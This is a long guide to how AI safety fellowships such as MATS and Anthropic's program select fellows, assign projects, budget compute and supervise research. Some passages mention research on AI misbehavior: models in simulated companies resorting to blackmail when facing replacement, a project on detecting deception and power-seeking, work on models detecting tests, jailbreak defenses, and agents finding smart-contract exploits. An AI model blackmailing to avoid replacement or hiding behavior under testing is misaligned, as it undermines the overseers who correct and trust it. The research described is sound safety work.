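Nanda asks applicants for much more work, and earlier in the process. For the cohort that began in January 2026, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose, and could spend two more hours on a summary. Nanda wanted to learn something new from each write-up and looked for clear writing, a good choice of problem and skepticism about one's own results. Applicants did not need previous research experience.

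Those who did best entered the online phase, which Nanda calls the exploration phase. They spent three weeks part-time learning tools and trying small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Their performance in the sprint largely determined who would join the research phase. Nanda had used a similar system in winter 2023-24, when 30 people entered the training phase and 10 went on.

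Two weeks of research can show things that a résumé or interview can't, such as whether someone drops a failing idea in time. It also helps people without conventional credentials. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had done little or no interpretability research before. Working in pairs makes it harder to tell who did what, but it tests how people collaborate, and fellows also work in pairs during the research phase.

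At 20 hours a week in the part-time weeks and 40 a week in the sprint, the exploration phase takes each person 140 hours. The 24 people who don't advance spend 3,360 hours on it, nearly as much as the 3,840 hours that eight fellows work in the research phase. They are paid, however, and Nanda reports that the median participant considered the phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Five people who did not advance in summer 2025 found other MATS mentors through it. The phase is more unfair to people who can't take part at all, because few employees can get two weeks off at a month's notice.

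The first task is harder to defend because it is unpaid. If ten people applied for each exploration place, the 288 rejected applicants would have spent at least 3,456 hours on it. Nanda argues that the task is realistic practice and says that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to pursue research careers, but applicants who hated it are less likely to have written to him. Pivotal, which runs another AI safety fellowship, makes a more general case for applying in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, pointing out that a given applicant's chances may be well above the average rate. But many people apply to as many programs as they have energy for, so a 12-hour application may displace several shorter ones. A two-hour first task, with the long one reserved for perhaps 100 people, would take less time from applicants with little chance, though it might also screen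 out the unusual candidates Nanda is looking for.

Nanda's choices differ from those of the central process. Twenty-three of his trainees also went through central screening for summer 2026, and 14 failed it. Streams still ranked eight of those 14. They ranked five of the nine who passed, almost the same proportion. Some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own, so they don't prove that the central score was wrong, but they show that it would have excluded people whom an experienced mentor wanted after seeing their research.

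The two processes also have opposite rules on AI. Nanda encouraged applicants to use language models because he wanted to see how well they would do research with the tools they would have on the job. MATS forbids applicants to write any part of the application with a language model unless a particular test allows it. This ban is hard to enforce. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 people took a research-judgment test for summer 2026, and MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. The flagged applicants' average score, 64, matched that of the top group, but streams ranked only three of the 24. Nanda's approach doesn't require policing AI use, but AI agents can now do much of a 12-hour project, so a good write-up is weaker evidence of the applicant's own judgment than it was in 2025. A short conversation about why the applicant chose each experiment would help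 mentors assess that judgment.

### Anthropic's criteria and process

Anthropic selects fellows before matching them with projects and mentors in a separate process. For its May and July 2026 cohorts, it described a selection process with an initial application and reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Anthropic mentors therefore have less screening to do than MATS mentors, but may also have less say over who is in the pool of fellows.

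Anthropic looked for fellows who were fluent in Python, had a strong technical background, wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, and could implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly. Experience with machine-learning research or language models helped but was not required. The most distinctive criterion was interest in a full-time job at Anthropic. MATS, by contrast, asks for commitment to reducing AI risk and says it has no financial stake in the AI industry.

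Anthropic does not appear to have published an acceptance rate for its fellowship. One fellow wrote on social media that they were one of 32 people chosen from more than 2,000 applicants, which would be a rate below 1.6%. If that is right, the fellowship is at least twice as selective as MATS, and its promise to take people "regardless of previous experience" will help only those who can show exceptional ability in some other way.

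### Whether application scores predict mentors' ratings

Mentors rate MATS fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The unsigned analysis compares these ratings with what MATS knew about each fellow when they applied. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers coding scores. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers a wider set of features, including education. From summer 2025, these features also include reviewers' scores for research independence and publications. Each cohort has ratings for 55 to 71 fellows.

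| Cohort | Coding score and admission (AUC) | Coding score and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings explained by all features | The same, corrected for the number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 0% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% | 12% |

The last column applies a standard correction for the variation that even meaningless features explain by chance in a small group. The correction assumes that the models used five features in the first cohort and nine in the other two. Five random numbers per fellow would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 fellows, slightly more than the real features did in winter 2024-25. The analysis summarizes its results as "<25%", but its uncorrected figures for the two later cohorts are 25% or higher.

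Coding scores, then, helped applicants get in but had no visible relation to how mentors later rated them. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That goes further than the evidence allows, because mentors rate only the people they admitted. Suppose coding and research skill, each marked out of 10, matter equally for good work, and a program admits people whose marks add up to 14. A fellow with 9 for coding and 5 for research does as well as one with 5 for coding and 9 for research, so the coding mark predicts nothing among fellows, even though it helped identify good applicants. To find out how useful the test is, a program would have to admit some people at random from just below the cutoff and compare their work with that of the other fellows.

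The ratings also don't separate a fellow's qualities well. A single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of their variation, so a mentor who thinks well of a fellow's research tends to give high marks for mission commitment too. The rater is often the person who chose the fellow. As of May 2026, the first cohort to go through full central screening had not yet been rated, and partial central review in winter 2026 had produced no visible rise in the ratings.

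A mentor can still use application scores to rule out people who are unlikely to succeed. Choosing among the strongest fifth is "largely guesswork", according to the analysis, so a mentor with ten hours for selection would do better to give a few finalists a realistic piece of work than to reread their applications. Many rejected finalists are therefore probably about as good as the people who got in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* criticizes organizations for sending everyone the same rejection letter however close they came. Telling finalists that they nearly got in would take almost no effort, and MATS already encourages people to apply again.

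## Choosing projects and handing them out

Some fellows know their project before they apply, and others learn it only after they arrive. Applicants to SPAR, a part-time program of mentored research, choose among projects that mentors have already defined. Applicants to MATS choose a stream, so they know the subject but perhaps not the exact question. Anthropic admits fellows first and matches them with a mentor and a project later. Choosing the project late gives the fellow more say but can use up weeks of a short program.

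### Four ways to assign a project

The mentor can assign a project. Anthropic comes close to this in its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, where it promises each fellow a "concrete, scoped project" that fits their background. Applicants who reach the later stages of selection discuss their interests and possible directions with potential mentors, so they can influence the project they get.

Alternatively, the mentor can offer a list of projects. SPAR published 137 projects for spring 2026. In one of them, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley proposed to detect internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and stop the model before it acts. Their description named the technique, representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns in a model's internal activity. It also named the Anthropic research from which they took the harmful behaviors. Anyone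 who joined them would carry out a plan whose main parts were already decided.

A mentor and fellow can also shape the project together. The mentor might bring a broad question, such as why models lie about their results, and the fellow might propose the setting, the models and the first test.

Finally, the fellow may bring the idea, and the mentor approves it, asks for changes or turns it down. The most independent programs work this way. Members of the MATS Residency, for example, set their own agendas.

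### Pitches at Anthropic and in other lab-led programs

Anthropic's mentors pitch research ideas in short presentations, and each fellow picks one. Fellows can still change the idea, since Anthropic says they "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors". For the pilot, Anthropic scheduled both matching and onboarding for March 2025, so it evidently wanted fellows to settle on a project within a few weeks.

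A fellow who chooses a pitch is usually choosing a supervisor too, as in MATS's Anthropic Stream. Fellows may therefore prefer a slightly less interesting question from a mentor who responds to messages, and it is sensible to ask about a mentor's availability before deciding. Mentors risk having nobody pick their idea. They can pitch it again to the next cohort, but an idea that attracts nobody twice may need rethinking.

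A cohort needs fewer projects than it has fellows. In its advertisement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic gave three past projects as examples and credited two fellows by name on each. If everyone worked in pairs, a cohort the size of the pilot's, 10 to 15 people, would need five to eight projects. Pairs also fit the pilot's aim of making every fellow a first or joint first author of a paper, which would be hard with five people on one project.

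Lab-led MATS streams differ in how much choice fellows have over their projects. Fellows in the Anthropic Stream hear pitches from dozens of researchers, so they have more options than one mentor could offer.

Neel Nanda's stream at Google DeepMind relies more on fellows' ability to find a problem within boundaries he sets. According to MATS, he starts with what the field still needs to achieve before artificial general intelligence arrives, then looks for the parts that researchers can study on today's models. Examples include finding out why a model did something that looked alarming and preventing models from detecting that they are being tested. The method can be as simple as editing a model's written reasoning and watching what changes. Since mid-2024 Nanda has become more pessimistic about ambitious attempts to understand models fully, so an applicant who wants to do that kind of basic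 science would be a poor match.

Before the research phase starts, Nanda has seen how fellows choose problems within those boundaries in both the application task and the research sprint. Unlike a mentor who has only read a résumé and held one interview, he can therefore judge how much freedom to give them.

MATS's OpenAI stream in autumn 2026 also considered applicants' ideas early, through a written research proposal and an interview. This shows what the mentors selected for, but not whether fellows later worked on their own proposals.

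For its own fellowship, OpenAI published priority areas rather than projects. The areas include ethics, privacy-preserving methods, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI said the program would support "independent safety and alignment research" and that fellows would work closely with its mentors, but it did not say who would choose the projects. The breadth of the areas and the word "independent" suggest that fellows have a good deal of freedom, but this is a guess until members of the first cohort describe their experience.

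### Matching the method to the fellow and the time

Finding a good question takes time, and programs vary greatly in length. If a fellow needs three weeks to settle on their own idea, that takes up a quarter of a 12-week program, about 17% of a four-month one and 3% of a two-year residency. A newcomer may need longer because they don't yet know which ideas other people have already tried.

For a newcomer with ten or twelve weeks, the mentor should do most of the choosing. Assigning a single project is quickest and makes sense when the mentor knows the fellow's skills well or needs one particular experiment. Offering a short list takes more preparation, but it lets the fellow choose based on what they enjoy and can do, which they know better than the mentor does even after an interview and a work test. A fellow who picked their project is also more likely to persist when the code breaks.

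Shaping a project jointly takes extra hours of the mentor's time in the first weeks. It works best when the fellow knows something the mentor doesn't, as a security engineer might on a project about cyberattacks. It also teaches fellows to judge which questions are worth asking. Someone who only carries out other people's plans learns little about this, and carrying out plans is the part of research that AI agents are taking over fastest.

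Projects based on fellows' own ideas suit long programs and experienced people. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a member of the MATS team, explains why MATS is poorly suited to training "connectors", people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes open new lines of research. MATS then lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, but the writer thought 12 to 24 months would be ideal. MATS also selected fellows to fit established mentors, which made it harder for someone with an unfamiliar idea to get in. The MATS Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months, now covers the writer's ideal range.

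But long experience in another science is not enough for full independence. Anthropic's Residency is for people who can already frame a research agenda, yet Anthropic says residents will work on problems its researchers have outlined. This makes sense because residents may be new to machine learning, and those who stay for only six weeks could spend all of that time discovering that their first idea was impractical.

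A mentor should also hesitate to approve an idea far from their own expertise, however good the fellow is, because the mentor would be slow to notice mistakes and would have less to say in a reference letter. A reasonable compromise for most first-time mentors is to offer two or three projects they would be glad to do themselves, then let the fellow choose one and change the details.

### What makes a project suitable for an outsider

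A suitable project has an early experiment that can show whether the idea is worth pursuing. Suppose a fellow has 12 weeks and two ideas, each with a 40% chance of working. If testing the first idea takes all 12 weeks, the fellow has a 40% chance of success. If a failure would show by the end of week two, the fellow could switch to the other idea, which raises the chance to 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), provided ten weeks are enough for the second attempt. Mentors can test a pitch by asking what the fellow could learn in the first two weeks. If the fellow would still be building infrastructure then, the project needs a smaller first version.

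The project should also produce a result within three to six months. The lab fellowships last four to five months, while MATS is shorter unless the fellow gets an extension. Pivotal's program, which has mentors from Google DeepMind and other organizations, is shorter still, at nine weeks. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that most fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and that about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. Some surely stayed to start something new, but the figure still suggests that nine weeks is often too short to finish with a subject. A mentor with a short program should therefore propose a question to which even a partial answer would be useful.

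Fellows will soon be applying for jobs, so they need something they can publish. OpenAI expects a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. A benchmark or dataset is often safer for a newcomer because it can be useful even if the models behave as expected. Before a fellow starts a paper that tests a single surprising hypothesis, the mentor should work out what the fellow could publish if the hypothesis is false.

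Last, the project must not depend on confidential systems. A fellow who needs an unreleased model, private user conversations or the lab's training code could lose weeks waiting for permission, and the lab might later object to publishing the results.

One project that Anthropic describes meets all these conditions. Fellows put 16 leading models from different developers into simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail. The fellows could have learned a lot from one scenario and one model before scaling up, and adding another model required no new method. An outsider could run the whole experiment on publicly available models. The project's weakness is that the companies were fictional, and a model might behave differently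 in a real one.

Another example involved smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move money automatically. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, with Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng as mentors, built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million, along with two previously unreported vulnerabilities. The code of many such contracts is public, and the amount an attacker could steal gives a clear measure of success. Before pitching research on attacks, though, the mentor should decide which details the fellows can safely publish and whom they must warn first.

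### How access narrows the choice

Anthropic has relaxed its access rules slightly. At the launch, it said that fellows would conduct all projects with open-source models and publicly available APIs, which let programs send requests to models on a company's computers. In its 2026 advertisements, it says that fellows will "primarily" use external infrastructure, which leaves room for exceptions.

The two projects described earlier on AI agents that do alignment research are examples of an exception. Both involved fellows and included tests on Claude models that outsiders could not have run. The fellows may have had special access, or employees may have run those tests for them. The second arrangement is easier for a mentor to set up. The fellow develops and tests a method on public models, and an employee repeats the decisive experiment inside the lab. The project then doesn't depend on the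 internal test, but running that test takes more of the employee's time.

The kind of access a fellow has determines which questions they can answer. An API is enough for studying how a model behaves, including whether it deceives users or resists a jailbreak. It usually doesn't let researchers see the model's internal activity, so most interpretability projects need an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Projects that retrain a model in ways the API doesn't support also need one. Neither kind of access helps researchers learn how a company trained a particular closed model or what the company's monitors catch in real use.

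Anthropic's launch announcement gives a rough idea of which subjects suited outsiders before the fellowship existed. Anthropic listed 18 examples of earlier work and marked those that came out of collaborations between its mentors and external researchers. Ten of the 18 had the mark:

| Research area | Examples listed | From outside collaborations |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness and AI control | 6 | 4 |
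| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave) | 5 | 3 |
| AI welfare | 3 | 2 |
| Scalable oversight | 2 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 0 |

The unmarked examples included an expanded bug bounty for Anthropic's safety systems and *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models*, both of which would have been hard for an outsider to do. But eighteen examples picked for an advertisement can't establish a pattern, and fellows soon filled the gap in interpretability. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who worked on open-source tools that trace some of the internal steps behind a model's answer. On supported models, users can also change internal features and see how the output changes.

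A project can be useful inside a lab even if the fellow has limited access. Anthropic reports that one fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few attacks of each kind. The company calls this work a key component of its safeguards under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections for models that could help people do serious harm. The account comes from a recruiting page, so "key" may be generous, but the example shows that a method can be worth pitching to an outsider even when the system it will protect is confidential.

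Anthropic promises more access in its newest programs. Residents will work with frontier models, and Conceptual Reasoning fellows will get frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools. "Frontier models" may not mean unreleased ones, because Anthropic also sells access to very capable models through its public API. Applicants whose research requires an unreleased model, or access to a model's internal activity, should ask whether they will get it before accepting an offer.

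OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its fellows receive API credits and "other resources as appropriate", but no access to internal systems, and OpenAI mentions no exceptions. An OpenAI mentor should therefore pitch only projects that a fellow could finish without that access. The announcement doesn't specify whether fellows may use their computing support for other companies' models, which matters for any project that compares developers.

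### Computing budgets

In the pilot, Anthropic budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, data from human participants and other research costs. Fellows shared this money, so a project with an expensive month could presumably use what others hadn't spent. The current figure is about $15,000 a month for computing alone, and according to the 2026 advertisements, fellows also get funding for other research expenses.

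The monthly amount has risen from $10,000 to $15,000 per fellow, but the program has shortened from six months to four, so it still comes to $60,000. Fellows can now run larger experiments at any one time, but the total available for the main program has grown only by the separate allowance for other expenses.

Wen and colleagues spent $22 an hour on their AI agents and experiments. At that rate, a fellow's monthly budget would pay for roughly 680 agent-hours, and two fellows on one project would have twice that. This is ample for most studies of model behavior and for retraining small models, but far too little for training a large model from scratch.

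MATS has promised up to $16,000 a month for technical projects in winter 2027. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* lists $2,000 a week for MATS, or about $8,700 a month. The map also lists a lower stipend than MATS has announced for that winter, so both of its figures probably describe an earlier cohort. Pivotal offers at least £2,500 for its whole nine weeks, which per month is about a tenth of Anthropic's rate. A mentor there would have to favor small models and short experiments, or find more money.

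| Program | Who sets the project | Models and tools | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Mentors pitch; fellows choose and help shape | Mainly public APIs and open-source models | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | API credits; no internal systems | Amount not stated |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Depends on the stream | Not stated | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects |
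| Pivotal | Not stated | Not stated | At least £2,500 for nine weeks |
| Anthropic Residency | Anthropic matches residents with problems its researchers outline | Frontier models | Own budget, amount not stated |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Anthropic matches a scoped project to the fellow | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools | Not stated |
| MATS Residency | The resident | Not stated | No preset cap |

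### Where the subliminal learning project came from

The best-known project from Anthropic's fellowship is probably the one on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquired a preference for owls from a teacher model's number sequences. It is a good test of how far an outsider can trace a project's origin.

Anthropic credits the paper, which came out in July 2025, to Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. Marks was one of the 14 potential mentors Anthropic named when it launched the pilot. Evans was not on that list, so the supervision extended beyond it.

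Cloud and Le were very likely in the first cohort, judging by the dates. Anthropic planned to match those fellows with projects in March 2025, about four months before the paper appeared. If Cloud and Le began on schedule, they chose a project and published the results in less than the six months the pilot allowed.

It is much less clear who had the idea. Anthropic had promised that mentors would supply ideas for potential projects, so Marks or Evans most likely suggested it. But in its descriptions of the program, Anthropic credits people for the finished work, not for the original question. Cloud or Le could have proposed it, or the team could have noticed the effect while studying something else. The last explanation is plausible because few people would have guessed that numbers could pass on a preference for owls. These are all guesses, and an account from one of the four would be much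 better evidence.

The project suited outsiders well, whoever thought of it. The fellows could have one model write number sequences, train another on them, and then ask the second model about its favorite animal. A small version is cheap to run and gives an early answer. Under the pilot's rules, the fellows should have been able to do all of this with public APIs and open-source models, and they had no confidential data to remove before publishing. Cloud now hands out projects too, as co-leader of the MATS stream with Alex Turner.

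### Projects on offer across four fellowships

It is hard to tell from individual pitches what mentors as a group want fellows to study. In December 2026, Garg examined this question from an applicant's perspective in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg had read many project descriptions while spending months applying for short research positions in AI safety, mostly without success.

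Garg took projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, a program in which teams form around research projects. Garg labeled each entry with one or more research themes to see which kinds of work the field was directing new researchers toward. Garg sees a project as something like a bet, because it shows which agenda a senior researcher is following and hints at how they expect it to reduce risk.

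Mentors choose projects partly because outsiders can do them. A lab researcher might think monitoring an unreleased model is the most important problem in the field and still propose a study of a small open-weight one. Project lists therefore leave out much of the work that requires confidential access, even when mentors consider it urgent.

Counts also depend on how the lists are organized. Each entry on SPAR's list is a single project, but a MATS stream can produce several, so SPAR's 137 projects could easily outnumber the streams of a program with more full-time fellows. A project can also have more than one theme. SPAR tagged the project by Song and Sun with alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If every tag is counted, the shares add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, someone has to choose each project's main theme.

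Many mentors in the four programs Garg sampled come from universities and nonprofits. The sample includes lab researchers only when they mentor through one of these programs, as those from Google DeepMind do at MATS and Pivotal. It leaves out the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run themselves. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to fellows who have already joined, so applicants have no full list to read. To find out which projects Anthropic's mentors think are worth pursuing, someone would need to collect their pitches, including the ones that no fellow chose.

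## Supervising a project from the first week to the paper

A 12-week placement leaves fewer weeks for experiments than most newcomers expect. According to MATS, fellows in the Anthropic Stream spend about a week trying out the projects that mentors pitch and join one in the second week. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez of Anthropic allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper and expects a first paper to take the longer end of that range. If choosing a project takes one week and writing takes four, seven weeks remain for research, and a two-week misunderstanding uses up more than a quarter of them.

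### Agreeing on how to work

Perez gives collaborators outside Anthropic a list of default norms, which they can ask to change. Each project has its own Slack channel and a weekly meeting. After every full day of work, the fellow posts in the channel what they did, what they will do next and what is slowing them down. The fellow also books a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing particular to discuss. Perez warns that a reply on Slack can take one to seven days, but skims the updates to see whether someone is stuck or doing unnecessary work. People with two or more first-author papers can work more independently.

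Some mentors may take a week to reply, but others are faster. According to the MATS program page, the mentor of an AI control stream typically answers within two days, and the mentors of a cybersecurity stream within one. A fellow with a slower mentor needs someone else to ask. Perez suggests that full-time fellows have at least one other meeting a week with collaborators.

The mentor should decide how often to meet the fellow, who stands in when the mentor is away, what the fellow should produce, and whether the fellow may question the direction or only the method. Half a page in writing is enough. It should also cover authorship and any approval the lab requires, because both are harder to discuss once there is a result to argue over. Fellows can choose their own hours, tools and daily routine.

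### The first experiments

For research on how models behave, Perez recommends trying the easiest version of an idea first. The fellow starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window and revising the prompt to correct the mistakes. If that isn't enough, the next steps, in order, are adding worked examples to the prompt, generating many answers and keeping the one with the best automatic score, and fine-tuning a model. Reinforcement learning comes last because it takes more computing and more complicated code. Coding agents have made the later steps quicker to set up since Perez wrote this, but a fellow can still lose a night to a training run for a bad idea.

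Perez also tries to keep experiments under about 16 hours, so the fellow can run one overnight, read the result in the morning and start the next one that day. Switching to a smaller model, or testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a whole dataset, often shortens an experiment enough.

This advice explicitly leaves out interpretability, where a fellow may not yet know the right question. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda divides a project into exploring, understanding and distilling, and says exploring often takes more than half the time. Suppose a model seems to be trying to preserve itself. The fellow might explore by reading its written reasoning until they suspect the model is just confused. They would then test this by changing the part of the prompt that might be confusing it. Distilling means making the evidence rigorous and explaining it to people who weren't involved.

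Fellows often feel they are failing while they explore, because they have no hypothesis to test. Nanda suggests they ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and consider other tools if they haven't. The mentor can help by saying at the start how long exploring may last and what sort of finding would justify going on. Within those limits, a fellow shouldn't need permission for any test that takes less than a day.

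### Weekly meetings

The fellow should set the agenda. Perez asks for slides with plots or tables, a list of questions, and proposed next steps in order of priority. The most important points should come early, since people tend to spend too long on whatever comes first. The fellow knows the results best, so the mentor will find it easier to rank the fellow's suggestions than to think of new ones. Proposing next steps also gives fellows practice at choosing experiments.

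That leaves the mentor to judge priorities and look for mistakes. Nanda says an hour and a half a week can be enough because research skills differ in how much time they take to use. Fellows spend most of their hours writing code, and they usually find out within minutes or hours whether it works. They may not learn for weeks or months whether a direction was good. An experienced researcher can often give a useful opinion on that in minutes, so debugging is a poor use of the meeting.

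The usual length of these meetings is unclear. MATS promises an hour a week, but *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS* (2026), by a MATS research manager, gives the default as 30 minutes, all spent on last week's research and next week's tasks. Over 12 weeks, that would total six hours instead of 12.

Fellows tend to ask for too little of a mentor's time. Perez lets collaborators book meetings whenever they like, but one of his Astra fellows commented under the guide that people in MATS and Astra routinely book too few. Scheduling meetings in advance is therefore safer than leaving fellows to request them. In a 12-week program, the first one-to-one conversation should probably happen in week two, because a third of the program is over by the end of week four.

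### Research managers

Before autumn 2023, MATS offered fellows optional sessions on planning, productivity and careers. The staff who ran them did not usually meet the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might see different staff, which made shared problems hard to spot.

During that autumn's extension phase, MATS and Perez tried a different arrangement, in which a research manager met each of Perez's fellows every week to ask about progress, the main bottlenecks, computing needs, and any feedback for Perez. The manager condensed the answers into a weekly report. Rocket and colleagues quote Perez as saying that these reports added "almost all of the value" of his one-to-one check-ins, and that he wished they had started sooner.

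MATS offered research management to most of the winter 2023-24 cohort and then asked mentors and fellows how valuable it had been. The last row of the table shows the size of grant they said they would have valued as much as the research manager's help.

| Reported benefit over ten weeks | Mentors, median | Mentors, mean | Fellows, median | Fellows, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accomplished | 10% | 12% | 10% | 14% |
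| Productive hours gained | 4 | 8.9 | 10 | 21 |
| Value as a grant | $3,000 | $5,900 | $1,000 | $1,711 |

All of these figures are self-reported, with no comparison group, and Rocket and colleagues' totals imply that only about 15 mentors answered. The answers are also hard to reconcile, because ten hours is 2.5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week, yet the median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more. A manager could achieve that by talking a fellow out of a pointless experiment, but people may also have picked round numbers.

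The mentors' other answers are more persuasive. One said the manager's check-ins brought up small problems and dissatisfaction that the mentor would probably have missed, and could then deal with at the next meeting. Another switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback fellows gave the manager. Fifty-seven percent of mentors said they would "probably not" have spent the extra time with their fellows themselves. Fellows also have a reason to keep problems from a mentor whose endorsement they need for an extension.

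One experienced fellow who worked alone thought the meetings were mostly a poor use of time, and 7% of fellows believed their mentor would have supported them better than the manager did.

By 2026 the job had become broader. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement for positions starting in January 2027, says that managers comment on papers, sometimes join the research team in a supporting role, and make sure there is a workable plan for finishing. They can specialize in theory, engineering, management or communication. Candidates need two to five years of relevant experience, which can be in managing projects or people instead of research. Limited research experience may still be a weakness, since 40% of the mentors who had a research manager in 2023-24 suggested that the manager could use more of it.

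Cameron Holmes, who managed research for MATS in London in 2025, describes a typical week in *About my Job*. Holmes met each fellow for about half an hour to discuss their experiments and help them prepare for the mentor's meeting. Holmes then spent about another hour per fellow on drafts, applications and notes for the mentor that left out anything sensitive. The work often didn't require a deep technical understanding, but Holmes had to make a conscious effort to push back. A manager who is supportive and uncritical early in a project can let a fellow run experiments that reveal nothing.

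A research manager can therefore tell a mentor that a project has stalled, but may not notice that a result is wrong. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions research managers in its published fellowship descriptions. Constellation may provide similar help to the fellows it hosts, but a mentor in those programs should be ready to ask the four questions personally.

### The research plan and changes of direction

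MATS fellows traditionally submit a written research plan about halfway through. In winter 2023-24, the plan had to describe a risk from AI (20 points), how the research could reduce it (40 points), and the planned work and outputs (40 points). Ten former fellows graded the plans, and the median score was 76. Many fellows reused parts of their plans in grant applications.

But week six is late for a first plan. By week three, the fellow should write a page that gives the question, the next two or three experiments, and a date for deciding whether to continue. The mentor should approve the question and the date, and can leave the rest to the fellow. The fellow can then write the formal plan by expanding that page, which they will have already tested.

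Perez considers it reasonable to switch projects when the team is no longer learning much from new experiments, since there are many other interesting questions. But the later a fellow switches, the less time is left for the new project. If writing starts after week eight, a fellow who switches at the end of week three has five weeks for experiments, and one who switches at the end of week six has two. After about week five, it is usually better to narrow the question than to switch. An extension allows more time, but a fellow who has just started over will have little to show the people who decide on extensions.

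*My Reflections on Doing a Research Fellowship* describes this kind of narrowing in a nine-week program on AI governance. The fellow spent much of the weekly meetings working out what they could realistically answer. Between meetings, they sent outside experts a document that took 15 to 20 minutes to read, then discussed the comments with their mentor. Technical fellows could do the same if the mentor agrees on who may see unpublished results.

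Fellows should be free to change their methods without asking, but they should get their mentor's agreement before changing the research question. In the Anthropic Stream, the primary mentor is the main decision-maker on a project's key milestones. Mentors should also tell fellows plainly when things are going well, because a fellow who underestimates their own work may abandon a good project. Halfway through the 2023-24 program, mentors tended to rate fellows' technical skill and knowledge of the field higher than the fellows did themselves.

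### The draft and the presentation

Writing a paper takes weeks, partly because it shows which experiments are missing. Perez often keeps a running document of plots and observations while experiments are running, which gives the team a starting point for the draft. Nanda tells fellows to choose the few ideas a reader should remember and build the paper around them. He jokes that the title, the abstract, the introduction and the figures each deserve as much time as everything else, because so many more people read them. He also wants any key limitation in the abstract, since many readers get no further.

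The fellow should write the first draft, make the figures and show both to someone who doesn't know the project. The mentor has to decide whether the evidence supports the main claim and whether the paper is ready to submit. It is best to settle the claim before the fellow writes the full text. If the mentor first questions it in a finished draft, the fellow may lose a week's writing.

MATS fellows also present their work at a symposium. In 2023-24 they gave ten-minute talks, which received an average of 15 audience evaluations each. MATS (2026) describes a poster session instead. A poster suits an unfinished project because visitors can object to a claim while there is still time to test it. The fellow can design the poster, but the mentor should hear a rehearsal and check that the poster contains no confidential or unsupported results.

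### Authorship and the lab's approval

Fellows are normally first or joint first authors on the resulting papers. Most projects in the Anthropic Stream lead to a paper with a fellow in that position. Nanda told applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025) that the typical fellow in his stream publishes at least one joint first-author paper at a top machine-learning venue. MATS says some research managers have co-authored conference papers they supported.

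None of these programs appears to have published rules on authorship, so it isn't clear how much a mentor must contribute to be an author, who decides the order, or what happens if one member of a pair leaves. The mentor should propose an order when the project starts and revisit it when the draft is ready. If there are two joint first authors, one name still has to come first, and agreeing in week one to toss a coin causes less resentment than having the mentor decide in week twelve.

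The rules on publication review are just as hard to find. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its public description whether the lab must approve a fellow's paper, how long approval takes, who owns the code or what fellows must keep confidential. The MATS program page doesn't cover these points either, so fellows with mentors at Google DeepMind can't learn from it which rules apply to them. Fellows may find the answers in their contracts.

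The lab may well want to see a fellow's paper even if the fellow has used only public models and has few company secrets to reveal, because the mentor is an employee and probably a co-author. Before the first experiment, the mentor should find out who reviews such papers and how long the review takes. If it takes two weeks, the draft has to be ready two weeks before the conference deadline. Any test that an employee ran on an internal model should be easy to leave out.

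A mentor may know from confidential, unpublished work that a fellow's idea fails, but be unable to say so. The honest course is to tell the fellow that the mentor advises against the idea for a reason they can't discuss, and to suggest another direction. Otherwise the fellow could spend a month on an experiment that the mentor's colleagues have already done.

### Extensions and unfinished papers

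About 75% of MATS fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for roughly 60% of fellows' total time at MATS. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones, normally the plan and the poster. In 2024, applicants generally also had to find outside funding, and MATS accepted 36 of 50.

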